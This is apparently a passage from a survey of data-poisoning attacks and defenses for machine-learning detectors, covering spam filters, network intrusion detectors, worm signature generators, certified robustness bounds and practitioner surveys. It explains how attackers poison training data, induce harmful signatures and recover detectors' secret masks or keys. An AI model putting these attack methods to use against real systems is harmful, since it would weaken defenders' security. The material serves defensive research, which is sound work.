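The test used Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with 54 features that record whether particular terms appear. The classifier trained on 200 emails, and the attacker added up to 40 more, or 20%. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm but did not account for the filter. The table shows the classifier's error with the threshold set to keep 99% of trusted examples.

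| Outlier detector | Error without poison | Error with 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Distance to fifth-nearest trusted example | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted examples | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| One-class SVM | 11.4% | 13.7% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% |

Without a filter, the same amount of poison raised the error on images of handwritten ones and sevens from 3.7% to 39.1%. Paudice and colleagues found that outlier detection was effective on these images too.

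One of the tricks that Koh and colleagues used was to place poisoned examples next to each other. This trick works if the filter looks for neighbours in the combined data, but not if it measures distance only to trusted examples. Against the second kind of filter, the attacker must place the poison near real data, and so needs to know where the real data lies.

Good substitute data provides this knowledge. If the filter accepts 99% of genuine examples, genuine examples that an attacker collects from the same source will nearly always pass, at least with their correct labels. An attacker who also controls the labels can add real examples with the wrong ones, which is called label flipping. Label flipping does less damage than optimised poison when there is no filter, but Paudice and colleagues found it much harder to detect, and more harmful once the defender used their filter.

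The results are therefore good evidence that attacks designed without regard to a filter produce obvious outliers. They are much weaker evidence about attackers who know about the filter. The experiments also gave the defender as much trusted data as there was in the classifier's clean training set, 200 messages for the spam task and 800 images for the digit task. Because the trusted examples had reliable labels, the defender could have trained on them alone and expected an error of about 11% on the spam task, whatever the attacker did. Trusted data is more useful as a filter when there is too little of it to train a good model, and these experiments did not test that case.

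Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the trusted data is clean. An attacker who has poisoned that data can shift the filter as well as the classifier.

### Sanitizing by time of arrival

Defenders of busy networks often have no clean data. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) presents a majority-vote method for this situation, which relies on a weaker kind of integrity. The method assumes that each attack is brief, so that most periods of the recording are free of it even if none is free of all attacks.

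They divided 300 hours of web traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate anomaly detector on each, which gave 100 "micro-models". Each micro-model then judged every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic. If $L_i(P)$ is 1 when micro-model $i$ finds packet $P$ abnormal and 0 otherwise, the packet's score is

$$\text{score}(P) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,L_i(P)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ can be equal or can reflect how many packets each micro-model trained on. The final detector trains only on packets whose score does not exceed a threshold $V$.

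They tested the sanitization method on two detectors, PAYL and Anagram. Anagram stores every distinct byte sequence of a chosen length that occurs in its training traffic, and scores a packet by the share of its sequences that are new (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, *Anagram*, 2006). Because it does not count how often a sequence occurs, a single attack packet in the training data is enough to make that attack look familiar. Without sanitization, Anagram detected none of the attacks on any of three web hosts, because similar attacks were already in its training data. With sanitization, it detected all of them and raised false alarms on 0.10% to 0.34% of packets. PAYL also improved but still missed 13% to 39% of attack packets, partly because some attacks had ordinary byte frequencies.

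An attacker who understands the assumption can break it by sending the same attack for long enough, without knowing anything about normal traffic. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data from which the final detector learned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the host. At their threshold of 0.35, the attacker needs roughly 65 of the 100 micro-models to accept the packet, so they must send it in slices that cover about eight days.

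The attack packet does have to stay recognisably the same. In another test, Cretu and colleagues put 20 disguised variants of an attack into each slice. The micro-models still rejected all 100 new variants in the final training data, because each variant contained mostly unfamiliar byte sequences. An attacker with a good profile of the site's normal traffic could instead try building poison from familiar sequences, which clean micro-models would also accept. The researchers did not test this approach against their vote.

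The remedy for persistent attacks was to have several sites exchange models of the traffic they had rejected. If one site's model has learned to accept an attack, the attack can then be removed from that model if another site flagged it as abnormal. In tests with one poisoned site and two clean ones, poisoning cut average detection to between 45% and 52%, and the exchange restored it to 100%. The quick version took less than half a minute but nearly doubled the rate of false alarms or worse, because it also removed patterns that were normal at one site and abnormal at another. A slower version, which tested the training packets again, took between 11 and 33 minutes and kept false alarms at or below 0.26%.

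The sites share abnormal models because normal traffic differs too much from one site to the next. That variation also makes poisoning harder, because an attacker would need a separate profile of normal traffic for each site to poison them all with traffic that looks ordinary. But sharing creates a new weakness, because a dishonest participant could report legitimate patterns as abnormal and so cause other sites to reject them. Cretu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

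### Checking against a corpus of normal traffic

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may spread too fast for people to analyse it by hand. An automatic signature generator collects suspicious traffic, looks for byte strings that the connections have in common, and blocks traffic that contains them. Autograph, an early example, looked for a single unbroken string. Its successor, Polygraph, could combine several separate strings to catch worms that change part of their code with each copy.

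*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes how to turn such a system against the network it protects. In Nelson and colleagues' summary of the attack on Autograph, the attacker's machine first behaves in a way that Autograph flags as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph finds the strings that these requests share, writes a rule against them, and blocks real visitors who send the same strings. To carry out this availability attack, the attacker needs to know which strings legitimate visitors will send.

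An obvious defence is to keep a corpus of known normal traffic and discard any signature that matches too much of it. The corpus does not clearly need to be secret, but it must be protected from tampering, or an attacker could fill it with worm traffic and prevent the system from blocking the worm.

In a 2007 follow-up, Chung and Mok argued that even a corpus no one has tampered with cannot solve the problem if normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, such as change or variety.

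Traffic changes because sites publish new pages and visitors search for new things. If a news site puts the date in each article's address, an attacker can predict part of next week's requests today. A corpus recorded before next week will not contain those requests, so a signature that blocks them will pass the check. The attacker can do this without seeing the corpus, by thinking of legitimate traffic that it cannot yet contain.

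Traffic is also varied, so most pages receive a small share of a large site's requests. Suppose the generator accepts any signature that matches less than 1% of the corpus. An attacker who induces it to write 50 signatures, each matching a different 0.8% of requests, will block 40% of the site's traffic, even though every signature passes the check. A stricter limit would make this harder, but a corpus of real traffic may contain a few worm connections, and a limit of zero matches would then reject the signatures needed to block that worm.

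Chung and Mok designed two attacks that a corpus-based check could not stop. They estimated the damage with a measure based on PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by the links between them, and ran experiments with Polygraph and a later generator, Hamsa. According to their results, the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon or Google. All three sites are public, so an attacker can collect excellent substitute data by visiting them.

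If a defender keeps the corpus up to date by continually adding new traffic, anyone who can send requests to the site can also add to the corpus, which then loses the integrity that made it useful. The same problem affects RONI's validation mail and the trusted data in Paudice and colleagues' filter. Normal data changes, so data that the defender locked away a year ago may be clean but out of date, while the newest data is the hardest to verify as clean.

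### Detectors with a secret random part

A random number makes a better secret key than training data does. Some designers have therefore built a secret random value into the detector, so that an attacker who knows all about normal traffic still does not know how the detector will process a packet.

The main threat to Anagram is an attacker who pads a malicious packet with normal content to lower the share of unfamiliar byte sequences. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo tested this by padding a worm's packets with long URLs that any visitor to the target website can collect. Anagram still caught every packet, because between 15% and 20% of the sequences had to carry the malicious code. But an attacker could lower the share further by spreading the code over more packets.

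Anagram's secret is a random mask that divides the bytes of each packet into two parts. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the higher score. For example, suppose 15% of a packet's sequences are unfamiliar. If they all fall in one half, that half scores 30%, and padding in the other half does not dilute it. The attacker does not know which bytes will end up together, so cannot tell where to put the padding. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo intended this to work even against an attacker who knows the distribution of the site's normal traffic. On average, the mask hardly changed the false alarm rate, though the rate varied more from one mask to another.

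The mask could not be completely random. Splitting a packet at every other byte would destroy the sequences that Anagram relies on, so each run of bytes assigned to the same part had to be at least ten long. The two parts also had to be of similar size. Without restrictions, a mask covering 100 bytes could have $2^{100}$ values, but requiring runs of at least ten leaves only about 4.5 million (about 22 bits). An attacker could therefore identify the mask with 23 yes-or-no answers if every question halved the number of possibilities.

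*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) confirmed that the mask does not stay secret. It presents an efficient algorithm, with a working prototype, that lets an attacker recover the mask by sending inputs of their choice for a short time. It also shows that an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than if there were no mask. This is likely because dividing a packet breaks up byte sequences that cross the boundaries between parts, so an attacker who knows the boundaries can place revealing sequences across them. The paper proposes a simple countermeasure.

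KIDS, a keyed intrusion detection system from 2010, used a secret key both to learn its model of normal traffic and to calculate each packet's anomaly score. In principle, even an attacker with a perfect copy of the training data could not reproduce the detector without the key. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) showed that an attacker who can send requests and learn something about the detector's response can recover the key with a small number of queries. The attacks worked in two settings, and the paper concludes that KIDS does not have the security properties its designers claimed.

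How long such a secret lasts therefore depends on how many informative answers the attacker can get, and time matters only because it limits that number. A detector has to treat similar packets similarly to be useful, so small changes to a packet can reveal which parts of it affect the score. A good cipher, by contrast, reveals practically nothing about its key, however many messages an opponent can have it encrypt. The defender can replace the detector's secret before an attacker has made enough queries. This is easy with Anagram's mask, because the trained model stays the same, but a new key for KIDS would require a new model.

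A defender can also hide the detector's answers, but attackers can learn them indirectly. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini note in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) that attackers can use response times and resource usage as well as a detector's yes-or-no outputs. Anagram's designers recommended sending suspicious requests to a separate, heavily monitored server, so that a false alarm would delay a visitor instead of blocking them. By their figures, the monitoring would slow a web server by at least 20%. An attacker who timed the replies might therefore learn which requests Anagram had found suspicious, and so get the feedback needed to recover the mask.

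Even a mask that stayed secret would do little against poisoning, because Anagram applies it only when testing packets. If an attacker gets a malicious packet into the training traffic, Anagram stores all of the packet's byte sequences as normal, and the packet will look familiar however the mask divides it. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo suggested that randomisation might also help against attacks on training, but left this for later research. They proposed instead to check training traffic on the monitored server and learn only from requests that produced a normal response, a defence that relies on the integrity of the training data.

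## Guarantees against an attacker who knows all the normal data

Some defences have a proven limit on the damage an attacker can do, even one who knows the normal data, the algorithm and the detector's current state. The proof has to assume some other limit on the attacker, such as a cap on their share of the training data or on the number of examples they can change. The defender then doesn't have to guess what the attacker knows, but the guarantee holds only if the assumed limit is correct.

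### How fast an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov proved limits of this kind for the centroid detector. They assume the attacker always knows the exact centre, as an eavesdropper who sees all the training data would. The detector starts with a centre $\mathbf{c}_0$ learned from clean data, ignores every new point it flags, and keeps its radius $r$ fixed. Operators usually tune the radius by hand after looking at alarms, and if the detector learned its radius instead, attackers could poison that too.

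The measure of the attacker's progress is the relative displacement. If $\mathbf{a}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from $\mathbf{c}_0$ towards the malicious input $\mathbf{A}$, and $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the centre after $i$ new points, then

$$D_i = \frac{(\mathbf{c}_i-\mathbf{c}_0)\cdot\mathbf{a}}{r}$$

This measures only movement towards $\mathbf{A}$, in radii. If $\mathbf{A}$ lies 1.5 radii from the original centre, the attacker needs a displacement of 0.5.

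With a fixed memory of $n$ points and the simplest updating rule, each new point $\mathbf{x}_i$ moves the centre by $(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{c}_i)/n$. The attacker's best point is $\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{c}_i + r\mathbf{a}$, which lies on the surface of the ball in the direction of $\mathbf{A}$. Each such point adds $1/n$ to the displacement, so $D_i = i/n$.

If the detector never discards anything, the weights of the new points shrink, and adding them up gives

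$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D_i}-1)$$

The total number of stored points has to grow by a factor of about 2.7 for each further radius the centre moves, so moving it five radii took 147,000 points in the earlier example.

Whether a detector with a fixed memory discards its oldest point or a random one makes no real difference to the attacker. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to the new one, which should keep the memory varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the displacement still grew linearly, and with 100 features it grew faster than under either of those rules. With many features, the stored points are far apart, so the attacker can place a new point well ahead of the one it replaces.

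### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

These results assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability $\nu$, and otherwise from legitimate users whose data still averages $\mathbf{c}_0$. When the displacement is $D$, an attacker's point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$, while a legitimate point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected change per point is

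$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n}$$

The centre stops advancing, on average, when the two forces balance at $D = \nu/(1-\nu)$. The full formula for the expected displacement after $i$ points is

$$\mathbb{E}(D_i) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

If the attacker supplies 5% of the new points, the expected displacement can't exceed $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$ radii. For a detector that keeps 1,000 points, it is 0.032 radii after 1,000 new points, about 50 of them the attacker's, and 0.052 after 5,000, so continuing the attack would add almost nothing. The limit rises to 0.25 radii if the attacker supplies 20% of the new points and to one radius at 50%.

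This limits the average displacement, but the centre could move somewhat further by chance, so Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. For a 5% attacker and a memory of 1,000 points, their formula allows a long-run standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the limit on the average. With a memory of 100,000 points, this bound falls to about 0.002 radii. A larger memory makes the guarantee more dependable, but the detector takes longer to adapt to legitimate changes.

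### Capping false alarms

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate point. But as the ball moves towards $\mathbf{A}$, some normal points on the opposite side fall outside it. The detector rejects these points and stops learning from them, although they would pull the centre back most strongly.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms. If the detector would reject more than a share $\alpha$ of legitimate points, it returns to its original centre. The limit then becomes

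$$\mathbb{E}(D_i) \le \frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 5% attacker, this limit is 0.058 radii if the cap is 0.5% and 0.063 if it is 1%. With a cap of 10%, it would be 0.17, more than three times the limit without false alarms. The proof only holds if the normal data is symmetric about the original centre along the direction of the attack, which may not be true when the detector uses kernel functions.

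To apply the cap, the defender needs a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate, which requires someone to work out which alarms were false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back from training, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough for a good estimate.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these limits on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew a random subset of 2,950 from 145,069 requests. They used 20 types of attack from Metasploit, a collection of attack programs for testing security, as the malicious inputs. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, and set the radius so that the ball held 99.9% of normal requests.

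In the first experiment, the attacker had full control of new data, and the detector remembered 250 requests, discarding the one nearest to each new request it added. The attacker needed roughly 5 to 88 poisoned requests, or 2% to 35% of that memory. These moved the centre about half as fast as the theory predicts for the simple updating rule, partly because not every point in the feature space corresponds to a possible request. Attackers can get close to the point they want by joining pieces of normal requests, and can hide the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, but this makes requests longer and more conspicuous.

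They then calculated what share of the traffic each attack would require, using $\nu = D/(1+D)$, and simulated the nearest and the furthest of the 20:

| Attack | Displacement needed, in radii | Calculated share | Failed in simulation at | Succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The formula predicted the outcome well, but the required shares are not very high. An attacker would have to spend a lot to generate 15% of the traffic to a popular website, but a small site may receive so few requests that one computer can generate that share. With false alarms capped at 0.5%, which Kloft and Laskov consider practical, the theoretical limit for an attacker who generates 5% of the traffic is 0.058 radii. The nearest attack needs exactly that much, so there is no margin for error.

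### When the share or the normal data changes

A defender may know the attacker's average share of the traffic but overlook how it varies. Suppose a site receives 10,000 legitimate requests an hour by day and 1,000 by night, and an attacker sends 500 an hour. The attacker supplies just under 5% of the traffic by day but a third of it at night. If the detector keeps 1,000 points and retrains immediately, one hour of the attack at night moves the centre by about 0.32 radii on average, enough for all 20 attacks in the test to succeed. Capping false alarms might prevent this, as might keeping several days of data.

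Changes in normal data cause a different problem, because legitimate requests pull the centre back to $\mathbf{c}_0$ only if their average stays there. If normal traffic drifts towards $\mathbf{A}$, the attacker has less distance to cover. Drift in any direction can also raise the false alarm rate, and the cap then restores the old centre even though normal traffic has moved away from it. Kloft and Laskov's test of the cap did not include drift, because they drew normal requests repeatedly from a fixed set of 500.

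Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed a more general method for systems that learn from one example at a time. Their attacker sees the system's parameters $\theta$ at every step and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. Each example is poisoned with a fixed probability. To limit the harm, they assign a number $\lambda(\theta)$ to every possible state of the system. Over a long run, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out, so the average loss cannot exceed

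$$\max_{\theta,\;\text{permitted poison}} \Big[\,\text{loss}(\theta) + \text{expected change in }\lambda\,\Big]$$

Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, and an optimisation program can search for one that gives a low limit. Bose and colleagues did this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In image tests with 1% to 5% poisoned data, none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the calculated limit.

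Computing the limit requires the distribution of normal data, which the operator seldom knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the system's settings using simulated or related datasets. For example, they tuned a classifier on several pairs of handwritten digits before testing it on ones and sevens. How well the settings work on a new data stream depends on how closely the stream resembles those datasets.

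### A limit on the worst loss after filtering

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered a defender who filters a complete dataset and trains a linear classifier on what remains. The attacker sees all $n$ clean examples, knows the filter and the algorithm, and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned examples. Their certificate is an approximate upper bound on the classifier's loss under any attack of this size.

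Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the filtered data. The total loss of the chosen model therefore can't exceed what any other model $\theta$ would have had on the same data. For a given $\theta$, the most damaging poison consists of $\varepsilon n$ copies of whichever permitted example $\theta$ fits worst. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of examples that the filter accepts, the average loss after training is at most

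$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y) + \varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Because loss is never negative, the loss on the clean examples alone is also at most $U(\theta)$.

For example, suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data, and the worst example the filter would accept has a loss of 2. With 3% poison, the limit is $0.05 + 0.03 \times 2 = 0.11$. Under the hinge loss, which Steinhardt and colleagues used, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so at most 11% of the clean examples can be misclassified. If the filter were looser and accepted an example with a loss of 20, the limit would be 0.65, which is almost useless.

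Every $\theta$ gives a valid limit, so the task is to find one that gives a low limit. The algorithm starts with a simple model. Then, $\varepsilon n$ times, it finds the permitted example that the model fits worst and adjusts the model to fit that example better. The examples it finds also form an attack, and running that attack shows how much damage is certainly possible. For convex losses and a fixed filter, this damage and the limit converge as the dataset grows, provided the algorithm can find the worst permitted example each time.

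The certificate relies on two approximations. The loss on new data must be close to the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable for a large dataset and a model with a suitable penalty on large weights. The filter must not discard clean examples that strongly affect the model.

### A filter that knows the true averages

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an "oracle" filter, which combines the distance and slab filters and uses the true average of each class, which no real defender has. They then tested the same kind of filter with averages estimated from the combined clean and poisoned data.

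| Dataset | Averages the filter uses | Poison, relative to clean data | Error without poison | Highest error in tests | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| Film reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% | – |
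| Photographs of dogs and fish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% | – |

The oracle protected both image datasets, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. It did much worse on film reviews, which had 89,527 word features. Most of these words do not indicate whether a review is favourable, but each one gives the attacker another way to alter an example without moving it far from the class average. The Enron emails were also easier to attack than the images. On both text datasets, the attacks did much less damage than the certified limit, partly because the limit allows fractional word counts, which no real text can have.

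The result on film reviews suggests that any practical filter of this form would also be vulnerable. A real defender has to estimate the averages, and more trusted data can only bring the estimates closer to the values the oracle already had. Hiding the training data would not help much either, because an attacker can estimate the averages from other reviews. The same poison should pass a practical filter if the attacker leaves a small margin for error in the estimates. To do better, the defender needs a filter that measures something else. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest checking text with a language model or using the correlations between features.

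A good result for the oracle is less informative, as the last two rows of the table show. When the filter estimated the class averages itself, the attacker could put most of the poison in one place and pull the estimate towards it. This turned the line between the two averages, and the slab with it, until the filter accepted examples far outside the original region. If two classes are equally large and all the poison goes into one, 30% poison can move that class's average 37.5% of the way to the poison, but 3% can move it less than 6%. This fits the finding that both image datasets remained safe with no more than 5% poison.

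Steinhardt and colleagues present the certificate as a tool for designing defences, because calculating it requires clean data that the operator of a poisoned system would not have. A company could use it to compare filters on a benchmark, but not to certify its own mail. The certificate also depends on $\varepsilon$. In the example above, doubling $\varepsilon$ to 6% raises the limit for the same model from 0.11 to 0.17. The certificate does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, or normal data that changes after training.

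### A filter that does not need the true averages

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, describe the filter of Steinhardt and colleagues as brittle when there are many features, and propose one that uses neither an oracle nor trusted data:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example's loss, which represents its pull on the model, and subtract the average gradient.
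3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. If they vary too much in that direction, discard the examples that lie furthest along it, using a random cut-off.
5. Retrain and repeat until there is nothing left to discard.

Poisoned examples can change the model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in the same direction, which makes that direction stand out.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker inspects every clean example and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of them. If the clean gradients have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, then with probability at least 90% the final model is close to one that training on the true distribution could have produced, in the sense that its average gradient on that distribution is at most of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Increasing the poison from 1% to 4% doubles this limit, but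 adding features does not raise it unless $\sigma$ also grows.

This guarantee does not cover normal data with many extreme examples, which make $\sigma$ large. It also contains an unspecified constant, so it does not give a defender a maximum error rate. On Enron mail with 1% poison, the method's error was about 7%, compared with 13% to 21% for other filters. Without poison, the error was 3%. These tests included the stronger attacks that Koh and colleagues designed to get past common filters.

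### Calculating the exact worst case

An upper limit may be much higher than the damage any real attack could do. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the worst case exactly for very small problems. They use mixed-integer programming, a method for solving optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Further equations describe every step of training and the final model's predictions on the test data.

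The solver then searches for the changes that cause the most harm. It keeps track of the most harmful attack found so far and an upper limit on the harm any attack can cause. If the two become equal, the solver has found the exact worst case. If it runs out of time first, the upper limit is still guaranteed to hold.

The attacker in this analysis knows the data, the model, its random starting values and the order in which training uses the examples. The attacker replaces or alters existing examples without changing their places in that order. The guarantee applies only to those starting values and that order, so a defender who retrains with a different random seed needs a new guarantee.

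All the models were linear, and the datasets were tiny:

| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Progression of diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 |
| Artificial half-moon shapes | 100 | 40 | 9, derived from 2 |

On the half-moon data, the solver could prove within an hour which label flips were worst only when the attacker could flip fewer than six of the 100 labels. The problem gets harder because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from about 75 million for five flips to 1.2 billion for six. On the diabetes data, the solver found a way for an attacker to alter 50 values and make the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

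Faster methods, such as the one in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), calculate a range that must contain the model's parameters after each training step. They also assume an attacker with full knowledge, and they scale to larger models, but the ranges can become so wide that the guarantee is useless. Sosnin and colleagues found that existing methods of this kind could guarantee only 0% accuracy in all the settings they tested. They attribute this to their datasets being smaller than those in earlier work.

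Exact certificates can cover much larger datasets if the attacker can change only labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for standard image datasets, whereas an earlier exact method, LabelCert, could handle only a few hundred training examples. Both methods treat the neural network as infinitely wide, which simplifies the mathematics of training, so their results are approximations for a real network.

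Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved a defence based on voting. The defender divides the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, trains one model on each part, and takes a majority vote. Each flipped label can affect only one model. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for one class and 300 for another, an attacker who flips 199 labels can at most change the result to 501 against 499, so the decision stands however much the attacker knows about the data.

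The original version of this certificate assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips each model can withstand and combine the results. On one image dataset, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than 1,000 models certified under the original assumption. These certificates do not apply to an anomaly detector that learns from unlabelled traffic, because an attacker poisons it by changing or adding examples.

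## How realistic the assumptions in published experiments are

A certificate holds no matter what the attacker knows, but most evidence about poisoning comes from experiments, in which researchers choose how much a simulated attacker knows. Many of these experiments assume an attacker with full knowledge. Some researchers regard this as ordinary caution, while others think it has drawn attention to attacks that few real systems face.

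### The case for a strong attacker

Barreno and colleagues expect most attackers to know at least something about the training data. They would rather overestimate this knowledge than underestimate it, which they describe as common practice in security research. Overestimating attackers wastes some effort, but a company that underestimates them may learn of its mistake only from a successful attack.

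Defenders can also overestimate how much they have hidden. Biggio and Roli give the example of gradient masking, which conceals how a classifier's output responds to small changes in its input. Attackers got around it by training a substitute classifier and using that to find effective changes. Biggio and Roli use full-knowledge attacks to estimate the worst case, and want researchers to test different systems under the same worst-case assumptions.

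Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that making an algorithm more robust against the worst attacks generally makes it less effective on average. An operator who guards against the worst case might therefore tolerate more false alarms every day to stop an attack that no one can carry out.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that research is often too generous to the attacker. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data, recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. About half the participants worked on models already in production.

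| What outsiders might reach | Closed to outsiders | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Submitting inputs to the model | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| The model's outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

The remaining participants gave another answer or none. Only 1.8% said that outsiders had access to all four, the answer that most closely matches a full-knowledge attacker.

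Grosse and colleagues also compared how much data attackers alter in published experiments with how much they might be able to alter in practice. An earlier review of 16 poisoning papers found that the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data in 13 of them, and more in the other three. As a rough guide to what a real attacker could reach, Grosse and colleagues asked participants how much of their training data came from public sources. About 30% said none and 20% said less than a tenth. At most 11% gave an answer in the range that most of the papers studied. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend more research on attackers who can alter less than 10% of the data.

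For each of the six kinds of attack they considered, including poisoning and backdoors, they found participants whose systems met the attack's assumptions, and they do not conclude that poisoning is unrealistic.

### What the survey leaves open

The 71.6% figure is a good reason not to assume that an attacker has the training sample. But an attacker with similar data may do nearly as much damage, and the survey did not measure how easily outsiders could collect such data. Grosse and colleagues leave open how precisely an attacker needs to know the victim's data distribution.

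Closed training data can also contain material from outsiders. Among participants who said their data was inaccessible, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. Grosse and colleagues warn that participants could report only the channels they knew about, so the real threat may be higher.

In another respect, the survey probably overstates what attackers can do. If half of a company's training data comes from the web, a single attacker probably controls only a tiny part of that half. Experiments that alter 10% to 30% of the data may therefore be less realistic than the survey suggests.

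The complaint about large amounts of poison applies less to research on filters and detectors. The main attacks on SpamBayes used about 1% poison, and Koh and colleagues used 3% to attack sanitization filters. The review of 16 papers concentrated on images, and the survey covered AI of all kinds, with only 13.7% of participants working for cybersecurity companies.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same experiments for different decisions. A full-knowledge test helps an engineer choosing between two detectors see which one fails first under a determined attack. It does not measure how likely an attack is, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to spend money on poisoning defences or on patching servers.

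### Estimating what an attacker can get

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method for estimating the risk to a particular system. The system's owner chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. One question asks how easily this attacker could learn the exact training set, and another asks how easily they could find or create a similar one. The answers become scores between 0 and 1. To estimate how feasible an attack $a$ is, FRAME multiplies the scores for all the conditions that the attack depends on:

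$$F(a) = \prod_{f}\text{Score}(f)$$

For example, suppose the exact training set scores 0.1, a similar dataset scores 0.8, and the other conditions for a poisoning attack multiply to 0.5. An attack that uses the exact training set then scores 0.05, and one that uses a similar dataset scores 0.4. To get a risk score out of 10, FRAME rescales these values and combines them with published success rates and the owner's view of how much harm the attack would do.

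Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. One was an online shop's model for ranking product reviews. The attacker could pose as a buyer and submit reviews, and could collect plenty of substitute data because the shop displays its reviews publicly. Evasion by trial and error scored 6.0, and evasion using a substitute model scored 5.6. No poisoning attack ranked in the top five.

Three experts examined FRAME's output for each system and rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The rankings therefore look sensible to specialists, but this is weaker evidence than a record of predicting real attacks. The published success rates are another weak point, because Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract them from papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. The rates also depend on the original experiments' assumptions, such as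 that the attacker's data comes from the same dataset as the defender's.

Multiplying the scores also treats each condition as a separate obstacle. If an outsider scores 0.2 for seeing the normal traffic and 0.2 for adding to it, the product is 0.04, even though breaking into a single router might allow both.

### Averages over easy and hard targets

A published success rate can also hide wide variation. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked an image classifier by altering 1% of its training images. They took 100 pictures of planes and tried to make the classifier mistake each one for each of nine other classes, repeating every attack eight times. On average, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time. But the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and class, and less than 40% of the time for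 17% of them.

The average is a poor guide for most attackers. An attacker who can use any of the 100 pictures can choose the easiest, but the contractor who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's bid has only one target, which may be easy or hard. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by its results on the hardest targets, and that defenders should find and protect the easiest ones.

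They also found a way to predict which targets are easy to attack without running an attack. They trained many models on clean data and recorded how often the models labeled each picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the pictures labeled correctly least often, but as little as 47% of the time for some classes on those labeled correctly most often. An attacker with good substitute data could presumably choose targets in a similar way.

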